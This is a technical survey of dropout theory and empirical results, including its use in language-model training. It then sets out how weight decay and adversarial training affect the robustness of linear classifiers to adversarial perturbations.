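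For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, Hinton and colleagues note that multiplying the weights by p gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of the thinned networks' predictions. Let hⱼ be the output of hidden unit j. Under a given mask, the logit for class k is Σⱼ wₖⱼ rⱼ hⱼ + bₖ, and the log probability of the class is this logit minus a term that is the same for every class. Averaging the log probabilities over all masks replaces rⱼ with its mean, p. Rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one removes the common term and leaves the softmax of Σⱼ p wₖⱼ hⱼ + bₖ, which is the output of the network with its weights multiplied by p. Geometric means of probabilities sum to at most one, so rescaling never lowers them. The scaled network therefore gives the correct class a log probability at least as high as the thinned networks' average.

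With more hidden layers the result is only approximate. To test the approximation, Srivastava and colleagues drew k random thinned networks for each MNIST test image and averaged their predictions. It took about 50 networks to match the error of the single scaled network. Larger samples did slightly better, but by less than one standard deviation. Weight scaling is a good substitute for the average, though this experiment can't show that averaging is why dropout generalises well.

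A comparison with Bayesian neural networks, which weight each model by how well it fits the data and the prior, gives some further support to the model-averaging explanation. The networks were trained on 2,932 examples to predict how cells splice RNA. An ordinary network with early stopping scored 440 bits, a dropout network 567 and a Bayesian network 623, where higher is better. The dropout network had thousands of hidden units and the Bayesian one a few tens, so model averaging was not the only difference between them.

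### Breaking up co-adaptation

Another explanation, which gave Hinton and colleagues' paper its title, is that dropout prevents co-adaptation. In ordinary training, each unit's gradient depends on what all the other units currently do, so a unit may learn to correct the mistakes of particular other units. Such co-adaptations can fit the training set well but fail on new data. With dropout, any unit may be missing, so each one has to be useful alongside many different combinations of the others. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to a theory of sexual reproduction, in which mixing two parents' genes favours genes that work well in many combinations.

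Their evidence was mainly visual. They trained two autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input, on MNIST with a hidden layer of 256 units. Without dropout, the units did not seem to detect anything meaningful on their own. With dropout at p = 0.5, they appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots. Fewer units were also strongly active at once, and the mean activation fell from about 2.0 to 0.7. But both networks had similar reconstruction errors on the test set, so the clearer features did not improve reconstruction.

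*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) gives more exact evidence by deriving equations for a two-layer network that learns from a "teacher" network with noisy outputs. In the simplest case, two hidden units learn from a teacher with one. Each unit's weights consist of a part aligned with the teacher and a part that is noise. Without dropout, both units train on the same examples and acquire similar noise, which adds up in the output. With dropout, each unit is kept with probability 0.68 at each training step, so the two often train on different examples. Their noise is then less correlated and partly cancels. Each unit aligns less well with the teacher because it receives fewer updates, but the network has a lower test error than it does without dropout.

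The best keep probability in this model is close to 1 when the targets contain no noise, and it falls as the noise increases. Dropout can therefore help even when training never repeats an example, as in this model. However, the effect of target noise on the best keep probability disappears as the learning rate approaches zero.

### Results on images, speech and text

Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout reduced test error on every dataset they tried. The table shows error rates for convolutional networks, whose early layers apply small filters across the image and whose last layers are fully connected. Street View House Numbers (SVHN) is a set of photographed digits, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

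| Dataset | No dropout | Dropout in fully connected layers | Dropout in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.95% | 3.02% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98% | 14.32% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 41.26% | 37.20% |

The further gain from dropout in the convolutional layers was unexpected, since these layers have few weights and should not overfit much. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that dropout there helps by feeding noisy inputs to the fully connected layers above.

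On MNIST, the lowest earlier error for a standard network that ignored the layout of the pixels was 1.60%. A dropout network reached 1.35%. Replacing its logistic units with ReLUs lowered the error to 1.25%, adding a max-norm limit lowered it to 1.06%, and enlarging the network to two layers of 8,192 units each lowered it to 0.95%. This last network did not need early stopping, even though it had more than 65 million weights and only 60,000 training images. Much of the fall from 1.60% to 0.95% came from changes other than dropout, although dropout made the larger network practical.

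The 2012 paper includes a direct comparison on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. A single convolutional network had an error rate of 48.6%, and dropout in one hidden layer reduced this to 42.4%. A later network with dropout reached 37.5% on the same test images, and an average of five such networks won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The runners-up used a different kind of model, so their results do not show how much dropout contributed.

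The gains were smaller in speech recognition and text classification. Dropout lowered the phone error rate of a six-layer speech recogniser from 23.4% to 21.8%, and the error rate of a news article classifier from 31.05% to 29.62%. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the small gain on news articles to the size of the training set, which had more than 200,000 examples and left little overfitting to prevent. Dropout did not help with very small training sets of 100 or 500 MNIST images, which the network could memorise despite the noise.

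### Comparison with weight decay

Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network architecture on MNIST, with three hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 ReLUs, under six combinations of regularisers. They tuned the strength of each regulariser on a validation set.

| Regularisation | Test error |
|---|---|
| L2 weight decay | 1.62% |
| L2, with an L1 penalty towards the end of training | 1.60% |
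| L2, with a penalty that keeps most units inactive | 1.55% |
| Max-norm limit | 1.35% |
| Dropout and L2 | 1.25% |
| Dropout and max-norm limit | 1.05% |

Adding dropout to L2 decay prevented 37 errors on the 10,000 test images, and adding it to the max-norm limit prevented 30. These differences are probably real, because in another of their experiments a dropout network's error varied little across ten random seeds (1.08 ± 0.04%). The difference between the first two rows is too small to mean much. The comparison doesn't include dropout or an L1 penalty alone, but it does show that replacing L2 decay with the max-norm limit, without dropout, reduced errors nearly as much as adding dropout did.

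### Dropout in linear regression

For a linear model, the average effect of dropout has an exact formula. Take one training example with inputs xⱼ and target y, and apply dropout to the inputs. The prediction Σⱼ rⱼ xⱼ wⱼ is now random. Its mean is p Σⱼ xⱼ wⱼ, and its variance is p(1 − p) Σⱼ xⱼ² wⱼ², because each rⱼ has variance p(1 − p) and the draws are independent. The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance:

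(y − p Σⱼ xⱼ wⱼ)² + p(1 − p) Σⱼ xⱼ² wⱼ²

Now sum over the training set. Let X be the matrix with one example per row and y the vector of targets. The squares of input j add up to the squared length of column j. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of these column lengths, the total is

‖y − pXw‖² + p(1 − p)‖Γw‖²

Substituting the test-time weights w̃ = pw gives

‖y − Xw̃‖² + ((1 − p)/p)‖Γw̃‖²

The second term is an L2 penalty with strength (1 − p)/p, which is 0.25 for p = 0.8 and 1 for p = 0.5. Unlike ordinary weight decay, it penalises each weight in proportion to the squared length of its input column, so the two methods are the same if every column has the same length. The penalty depends on column length because dropout noise is proportional to the input, whereas additive noise of equal variance on every input gives a plain L2 penalty.

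The difference matters when some inputs vary much more than others. Suppose two columns are perpendicular and have squared lengths of 100 and 1. An ordinary penalty ‖w̃‖² multiplies the least-squares weights by 100/101 and 1/2, so it mainly shrinks the weight of the weaker input. Dropout with p = 0.5 halves both. It therefore lacks the selective effect that Krogh and Hertz found for weight decay, of suppressing directions that the data determine poorly. An input that is zero in every training example gets no dropout penalty, so its weight keeps its random starting value.

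The earlier example of two inputs that are always equal also shows how dropout breaks co-adaptation. Without dropout, the weights (3, −1) and (1, 1) fit equally well. In the first pair, the −1 offsets the excess from the 3, so the prediction is badly wrong if either input is missing. Dropout's penalty is proportional to 3² + 1² = 10 for the first pair and 1² + 1² = 2 for the second, so dropout favours the second.

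The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so removing units is not essential. Srivastava and colleagues confirmed this in deep networks by multiplying each unit's output by a Gaussian random number with mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p, the same mean and variance as the noise in inverted dropout. Replacing standard dropout with Gaussian noise reduced the error from 1.08% to 0.95% on MNIST and from 12.6% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise doesn't remove any units, which suggests that sampling thinned networks is only one of several ways to get the benefit.

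### Logistic regression and deeper networks

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extend the result to logistic regression, which predicts the probability q of one of two classes from the weighted sum z = Σⱼ xⱼ wⱼ. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + eᶻ) − yz, where the label y is 0 or 1. Under inverted dropout the average of z stays the same, so the term yz is unchanged on average. The other term curves upwards, so noise in z raises its average. The increase does not depend on the labels and acts as a penalty on the weights. Approximating the curve with a parabola gives

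((1 − p)/2p) Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²

where i runs over the training examples. The new factor qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when q is 0.99, so large weights cost little in examples where they lead to confident predictions. A feature that is zero in most examples also adds to the penalty only where it is present.

Dropout should therefore be better than an L2 penalty at learning from rare but informative features, such as unusual words in a document. Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 75 training examples, 1,000 useless features and 50 useful ones that were each active 4% of the time. Where useful features were active, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty. On six real text-classification tasks, classifiers trained with an approximate dropout penalty were 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than those trained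 with L2. Since the penalty needs no labels, they also estimated it from unlabelled documents, which improved accuracy further on five of the six tasks.

The parabola fits poorly for very confident predictions, where the exact penalty behaves quite differently from weight decay. Suppose two features both equal 1 and p = 0.5. If both weights equal t, the exact penalty levels off at about 0.17 as t grows. Weights of 3t and −t give the same prediction without dropout, but their penalty grows without limit. Dropout thus discourages weights that cancel each other, but it may leave very large weights in place when they push the prediction in the same direction. Wager and colleagues note that dropout favours rare features that are "positively co-adapted" with others.

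Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, prove that dropout's penalty can stay bounded as the weights go to infinity, and can even fall as a single weight grows. They also construct data that suit dropout better than an L2 penalty, and data that suit the L2 penalty better.

The theory is less complete for networks with hidden layers. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) surveys results for a single hidden layer, where averaging over the dropout noise penalises the sum of a matrix's singular values. This penalty favours functions that depend on few independent directions. In simulations of a small network, *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning* (2017) found that dropout left almost the same error as a tuned L2 penalty.

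Dropout differs more from weight decay in deep ReLU networks. Another paper titled *Dropout* (2020) recounts a later finding by Helmbold and Long that the dropout penalty in these networks can grow exponentially with depth and does not change when the weights are rescaled. Weight decay has neither property. Helmbold and Long also questioned whether dropout prevents co-adaptation in these networks, while *Dropout* (2020) argues that it does.

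### The Bayesian interpretation and Monte Carlo dropout

Bayesian methods keep a distribution over weights, the posterior, instead of one set of weights. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, approximate it with a simple distribution in which each weight matrix is a fixed matrix with some columns set to zero at random. Drawing weights from this distribution is the same as drawing a dropout mask.

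They then choose the fixed matrices that bring the approximation as close as possible to the posterior, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The quantity to minimise is the average loss over random masks plus, approximately, an L2 penalty that comes from the prior. Training with dropout and weight decay minimises this sum. The underlying probabilistic model is a deep Gaussian process, a distribution over functions built in layers.

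This interpretation suggests leaving dropout on after training. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network T times, with a fresh mask each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures uncertainty. For regression, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to the spread to account for noise in the targets. This constant is proportional to the weight decay strength, as in the Bayesian account of weight decay.

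Gal and Ghahramani illustrated Monte Carlo dropout with about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the last training point, a standard dropout network confidently predicted an absurd value. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted poorly there, but the large spread of its predictions showed that they were uncertain. Some researchers later used this spread to detect adversarial inputs.

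The spread of predictions under random masks may not reflect true uncertainty. In linear regression, the variance of the prediction under these masks is ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ xⱼ² w̃ⱼ². This variance does not shrink towards zero as the training set grows, because p is fixed and the weights settle at non-zero values, whereas the uncertainty of an exact Bayesian posterior about the same weights would shrink.

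### Language models trained in a single pass

Developers have largely stopped using dropout when they train large language models in a single pass over the text. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline from a drop rate of 0.5 in the work of Hinton and colleagues to 0.1 in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and none reported for LLaMA.

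Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether this was the right choice by training BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at drop rates between 0 and 0.3. Models without dropout had lower loss on unseen text and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. The gap grew with the drop rate. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also gave worse results than leaving it out.

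When there is little overfitting to prevent, the noise from dropout mostly slows learning. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed setting the drop rate to zero for the first pass through the data and raising it with each further pass.

### Repeated data, fine-tuning and small datasets

Dropout becomes useful again when text is scarce and developers have to repeat it. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers raised the average score on six language tasks from 46.83% to 51.30%, but a rate of 0.5 was too high. Dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved the task scores.

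Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, studied how the benefit of dropout depends on how often the training text is repeated. They compared ordinary language models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. The mixture models did better on fresh text but overfitted faster and fell behind after about 32 repetitions. High dropout rates hurt both kinds of model when there was little repetition, but greatly reduced the damage from heavy repetition. With enough dropout, the mixture models stayed ahead even at 64 repetitions. No regulariser fully made up for the lack of fresh text.

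The two studies found different effects of weight decay. Gao and colleagues raised its strength from the usual 0.1 to 0.5 and improved the average score to 49.95%, still below the result with dropout. Jha and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.4 and found differences no larger than random variation. The range Jha and colleagues tested may have been too narrow, because they also cite a 2026 study by Lovelace and colleagues in which a tenfold increase in weight decay removed about 70% of the estimated overfitting effect at high repetition.

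Developers still use dropout in fine-tuning, where a model usually passes over a small dataset several times. Liu, Bauer and Manning left it on when they fine-tuned their BERT models for two or three passes, including those pretrained without it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that dropout during post-training helped a 135-million-parameter model keep its earlier abilities when it was fine-tuned again. Some experimental architectures use dropout from the start. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a language model that drops 15% of content tokens during training so that it relies more on its memory of earlier sentences.

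On small datasets, the timing of dropout can matter as well as its rate. *Dropout Universality* (2026) reports experiments with 20,020 short speech recordings and 50 training passes. Concentrating dropout early in training lowered the test loss of a simple feed-forward network by 0.136 ± 0.007 compared with a constant rate. For a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, a different schedule lowered it by 0.036 ± 0.037, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

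## How weight size limits or helps an attacker: the linear case

For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the worst change an attacker can make, and it includes the norm of the weights. Weight decay reduces this norm, but it protects against attacks only when it also leads training to a different decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

### The largest possible change in the score

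A linear classifier for two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, computes the score w·x + b, where w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, whatever the input. The attacker therefore looks for the δ within the budget that moves the score furthest toward the wrong class.

With an L∞ budget of ε, each |δᵢ| is at most ε, so each term wᵢδᵢ is at most ε|wᵢ|. The whole sum is then at most

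ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

The attacker reaches this limit by changing every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. FGSM makes exactly this change, so no other L∞ attack on a linear classifier can do more damage. With an L2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖w‖₂

and the attacker reaches the limit with a change parallel to w. In general, the damage depends on the dual of the norm that limits the attacker, defined as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size 1 or less. L1 is the dual of L∞, and L2 is its own dual.

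The margin, the size of the smallest change that reaches the boundary, is the absolute value of the score divided by the same norm. This gives |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁ for an L∞ attacker and |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ for an L2 attacker.

### Weights that the data never use

Some weights help an attacker without affecting clean accuracy. Suppose every image has 100 pixels but only the first is ever non-zero, and it is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Classifier A has weights (1, 0, …, 0) and classifier B has weights (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), both with b = 0. They give identical scores to every clean image because the other 99 weights multiply zero.

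| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a clean image | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
| L1 norm of the weights | 1 | 10.9 |
| Largest shift, L∞ budget of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| L2 norm of the weights | 1 | 1.41 |
| Largest shift, L2 budget of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The L∞ attack flips all of B's predictions and none of A's. The L2 attack flips no predictions, since it would need a budget of 0.71 against B and 1 against A. Each of B's 99 unused weights is small, but an L∞ attacker can exploit them all at once.

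Unused weights of this size are realistic, because the initial weights of a layer with N inputs are often drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs. Without decay, unused weights keep their initial values, as Krogh and Hertz showed. With decay at λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, they shrink from 0.1 to 0.01 in about 2,300 steps. If the first weight is still 1, the L∞ attack then shifts the score by only 0.2 and no longer flips it.

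The same thing happens in a simple non-linear network. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks with one hidden layer of m ReLUs, in which only the first layer's weights train. The inputs have N dimensions but never vary along ℓ directions, which are therefore unused. With high probability, the gradient of the output along the unused directions has length at least √(kℓ/2mN), where k is the number of active hidden units. If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this lower bound is about 0.35. When there are many more unused directions than hidden units, and enough active units have the right sign, a small change in a single fixed direction can flip the prediction for any input.

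Melamed and colleagues prove that, with L2 regularisation, the gradient along the unused directions is at most (1 − ηλ)ᵀ √(2kℓ/mN) after T steps, so it shrinks at the same rate as the unused weights in the linear example. Real images nearly meet the assumption. In MNIST, 153 of 784 directions account for 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do. But the protection covers only the unused directions. In experiments with smaller starting weights, which have the same effect as decay in this theory, attacks confined to the directions the data use needed perturbations of almost the same size as with larger starting weights.

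### The scaling objection

Halving all of B's weights halves its score to 0.5 and the shift from the L∞ attack to 0.545, so the attack still succeeds. The boundary and the margins stay the same because any positive multiple of w and b defines the same classifier. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) make this objection to the usual account of weight decay as a preference for small weights in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*.

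The objection also applies to deep ReLU networks without biases or normalisation. Halving the weights in each of l layers divides every logit by 2ˡ and leaves every prediction unchanged. So a small weight norm is not evidence of robustness. In the 100-pixel example, decay worked because it changed the direction of w, shrinking the unused weights while the training data kept the first weight from shrinking with them.

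### Rescaling the loss and shifting the data

Galloway and colleagues explain how decay can change the direction of w more generally. Let d(x) be the signed L2 distance from x to the boundary, so that w·x + b = ‖w‖₂ d(x). The cross-entropy loss of logistic regression, with ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), is then

ζ(−y(w·x + b)) = ζ(−‖w‖₂ · y d(x))

The signed distance y d(x) is positive for correctly classified inputs. The weight norm determines how quickly the loss falls as this distance grows, so weight decay rescales the loss by shrinking the norm.

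The scale determines which training examples influence the boundary. Each example counts in the gradient in proportion to the factor 1/(1 + e^(‖w‖₂ y d(x))). Suppose two correctly classified images lie at distances of 0.5 and 2 from the boundary. With ‖w‖₂ = 10, their factors are 0.007 and 0.000000002, so the second image has practically no influence. With ‖w‖₂ = 0.1, they are 0.49 and 0.45, so both images count almost equally.

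Under very strong decay, the loss is nearly linear over the whole training set. If the classes are the same size, w then points from one class mean to the other. The nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean, uses the same direction. Under weak decay, the few examples nearest the boundary determine its position.

Adversarial training acts on the distance instead. The worst L2 change of size ε moves every training input by ε towards the wrong side, so the loss becomes

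ζ(−‖w‖₂ (y d(x) − ε))

The data shift without changing scale. Galloway and colleagues conclude that the two methods can complement each other when ε is small. They prefer weight decay overall, because too much of it only makes the classifier underfit, whereas a large shift puts all the training data on the wrong side of the boundary.

### A penalty inside or outside the loss

For an L∞ attacker, adversarial training minimises the average of

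ζ(−(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁))

while L1 weight decay, which penalises absolute values instead of squares, minimises the average of

ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁

Adversarial training and L1 weight decay both discourage a large L1 norm, but the strength of the adversarial penalty depends on the example. If m is the score in favour of the correct class after the attack, and ε is the most the attacker can change each input feature, the loss rises with ‖w‖₁ at a rate of ε/(1 + eᵐ). This is 0.7% of ε for m = 5 and 99% of ε for m = −5. Under weight decay, the rate is always the penalty coefficient λ.

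Goodfellow and colleagues regarded the fading penalty as an advantage of adversarial training over weight decay, which keeps penalising the weights even when every example has a comfortable margin. With more than two classes, weight decay also overestimates what the attacker can do, because it assumes the attacker can change each class score separately. In their MNIST experiments with maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%, and weaker penalties brought no benefit.

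Galloway and colleagues reply that this was a single trial on a network whose architecture the paper did not report. They add that the penalty fades only if the classifier can be both confident and correct after the attack, which requires a small ε. They also fear that a large ε could teach the classifier to prefer wrong predictions. For a linear model, this fear seems misplaced, because a large ε pushes the weights towards zero instead. The adversarial loss is convex in w and b, so every local minimum is a global one, and setting all the weights to zero already gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

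### An exact equivalence for support vector machines

In one setting, a penalty outside the loss is exactly equivalent to a defence against an attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider linear classifiers that minimise

c‖w‖ + Σ max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0)

The second term is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example with a score of at least 1 on the correct side and rises linearly as the score falls below 1. If no linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, minimising this expression is the same as minimising the worst total hinge loss that an attacker can cause by moving the training points a total distance of at most c. This distance is measured in the dual of the penalty's norm, as in the formulas above.

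The proof has two steps. First, moving one point by δ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖ times the size of δ, so moving all the points adds at most c‖w‖ in total. Second, the attacker can add exactly this much by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, where the hinge loss is linear. Such a point exists for every w because the classes are assumed not to be separable. Without that assumption, the penalty c‖w‖ is only an upper bound on the added loss.

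This guarantee is much weaker than what the usual test of robustness requires, because the attacker must split one budget across all the training images instead of having ε for each image. With c = 1 and 10,000 training images, the attacker can move one image by 1 or every image by 0.0001. Xu and colleagues note that protecting against a separate budget of c for each of n points could require a penalty n times as large, which they consider too cautious. They use the theorem mainly to explain generalisation, by treating test points as slightly moved copies of training points.

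### Telling 3s from 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It had a clean error of 1.6% and an error of 99% under FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.25. Galloway and colleagues tested weight decay on the same task. They set the starting weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, which they call expert initialisation, and then trained for 10,000 steps with an L2 decay strength of 0.05. The FGSM error was 59%, and the clean error rose to 4%.

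Most of this improvement came from the starting weights, which alone gave an FGSM error of about 60% and a clean error of 5.2%. But decay also worked from a random start. After 50,000 steps with λ = 3.25, the FGSM error was 64% with an L2 penalty and 43% with an L1 penalty, and the clean error was about 4% in both cases.

An error of 59% is still worse than guessing, which would give 50%, but Galloway and colleagues argue that the error rate alone is not very informative. The attack on their classifier adds a faint 3 to each 7 and a faint 7 to each 3, and they judge some of the resulting images to be ambiguous even for people. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that people can easily read digits changed by this much. Both may be right, because the attack on the original classifier produced a pattern that did not look like either digit.

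Adversarial training did better against the attack used in training. Training on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 gave a clean error of about 4% and an FGSM error of about 29%, but it also concentrated the weights on a few pixels. Galloway and colleagues exploited this with an L0 attack that turned the pixels with the most extreme weights white. Changing about 20 of the 784 pixels reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. A classifier with no defence resisted this attack but not FGSM, and the one with L2 decay was reasonably robust to both.

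The weakness follows from the dual-norm argument. An attacker who can change k pixels by up to 1 each can shift the score by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. For example, one linear model might have 100 weights of 0.1, and another might have 10 weights of 1 and 90 of zero. Both weight vectors have an L1 norm of 10, so an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 can shift either score by up to 1. But changing ten pixels by 1 each can shift the first model's score by up to 1 and the second's by up to 10.

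Strong L1 decay also concentrated the weights on a few pixels, and Galloway and colleagues report the same weakness in that case. The choice between the L1 and L2 norms may therefore matter as much as the choice between adversarial training and decay. The L0 result for the classifier with L2 decay is weak evidence, because the attack targeted pixels that mattered to the other models.

Adversarial training failed altogether with ε = 0.5. At that ε, an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, so all images look the same and no classifier can do better than chance. Galloway and colleagues, though, present the failure as a sign that adversarial training is unstable.

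### Image size

Goodfellow and colleagues used the L1 formula to explain why adversarial examples exist. If n weights have an average absolute value of a, an L∞ attack shifts the score by εan. This shift grows with the number of pixels while the limit ε on each pixel's change stays the same, so invisible changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. They concluded that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

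Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both classifiers had a test error of 2.7%. The L2 norm of the change that fooled the classifier on 99% of test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image's width, but the change looked equally strong at both sizes.

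Whether larger images are more vulnerable depends on weight decay. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained a linear classifier on all ten digits at four image sizes. Without decay, its accuracy on 28 × 28 pixel images was 53.9% under FGSM with ε = 0.1. The table gives its accuracy on larger images under the same attack, as a fraction of that 53.9%.

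| Image width in pixels | Without decay | With L2 decay | Decay strength λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 84 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.0225 |
| 112 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

With decay, clean accuracy stayed within 1.3% of its original value. The paper's explanation is that larger images have longer input vectors, which changes the scale of the loss, and decay corrects that change.

Unused directions probably contribute as well. The images were enlarged by copying pixels, so the differences between copies are zero in every training image. In 50 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01, a decay strength of 0.01 shrinks the weights in these directions to about a tenth of their starting size, and the two higher strengths almost eliminate them.

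### Boundary tilting

A direction can help an attacker even if the data vary slightly along it. Tanay and Griffin show that a boundary can tilt a long way along such a direction with little effect on accuracy. In one of their examples, the data are Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle along the second direction changes only 0.2% of the predictions, but the tilted boundary passes very close to nearly all the data.

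The boundary's tilt can be measured by the angle between the weight vector w and the line that joins the two class means. If the boundary passes midway between the means, its distance from each mean is half the distance between the means times the cosine of this angle. The nearest-centroid classifier has an angle of zero.

Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on 3s and 7s at seven regularisation strengths and found that weak regularisation produced a large tilt. At the strongest setting, the angle was 4.8% of a right angle. At the weakest it was 92%, which by the cosine formula leaves about an eighth of the original distance to the boundary. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Weaker settings fitted the training set almost perfectly but had higher test error and closer adversarial examples. More regularisation therefore improved both accuracy and robustness up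 to the intermediate strength, but beyond it, robustness increased while clean accuracy fell.

Fitting corrupted examples can cause the tilt. Tanay and Griffin made artificial images whose right half was black in one class and white in the other, then replaced 5% of the images with noise. With suitable regularisation, a support vector machine misclassified some of the noise images, and its boundary tilted by 3.2% of a right angle. Without regularisation, it fitted every noise image, and its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle. The changes that then caused it to misclassify images were barely visible and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks.

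An L2 penalty prevented tilting only when it applied to weights on the pixels themselves. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, rotates the data and divides each direction by its standard deviation. In a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001, a weight of 1 after whitening acts like a weight of 1,000 on the original pixels. The penalty is based on the weight of 1, but the effect of an attacker's change to the pixels along that direction is multiplied by 1,000. After whitening, a support vector machine tuned for accuracy had a test error of 1.5% and a tilt of nearly 100%, and changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool it.

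This matters for deep networks, where most weights act on features computed by earlier layers rather than on pixels. Tanay and Griffin suggest that adversarial examples in deep networks also come from overfitting, through a non-linear form of tilting, but they acknowledge that they don't know how to regularise such networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

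### Benefits without noise

Regularisation can improve robustness even when the training data contain no noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) first proves this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The correct output for an input x is θ·x, where θ is an unknown vector of length 1. The attacker may change the input only at right angles to θ, so the correct output stays the same.

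Let w⊥ be the part of the learned weights at right angles to θ. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can shift the prediction by ε‖w⊥‖₂. If R is the expected squared error without an attack, the expected squared error under attack is

R + ε²‖w⊥‖₂² + ε‖w⊥‖₂ √(8R/π)

R is the sum of two squared errors, one along θ and one equal to ‖w⊥‖₂². Both count equally without an attack, but an attack increases the loss from the second. A ridge penalty (an L2 penalty in linear regression) increases the error along θ and reduces ‖w⊥‖₂. The table gives values from the theorem's formulas for twice as many weights as training examples and ε = 0.4.

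| Penalty strength λ | Squared error along θ | Squared length of w⊥ | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The best penalty is close to zero without an attack and clearly positive under attack. The gain from using it is small here and larger when there are more weights per example. But with eight times as many weights as examples, the unpenalised solution has an error of 1.09 under attack, which is worse than always predicting zero. Much of the improvement there comes from making smaller predictions.

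The scaling objection doesn't apply to regression, because the output has to match a numerical target and halving the weights changes the error. Donhauser and colleagues therefore also study classification, using logistic regression with L∞ adversarial training and an L2 penalty. One simulation used 1,000 training examples with 8,000 inputs each, only one of which determined the label. Once the penalty was small enough for the classifier to resist every attack on the training set, reducing it much further raised both the clean and the robust test error. Robust error also rose when the training attacks could not change the true label, so label noise was not the cause.

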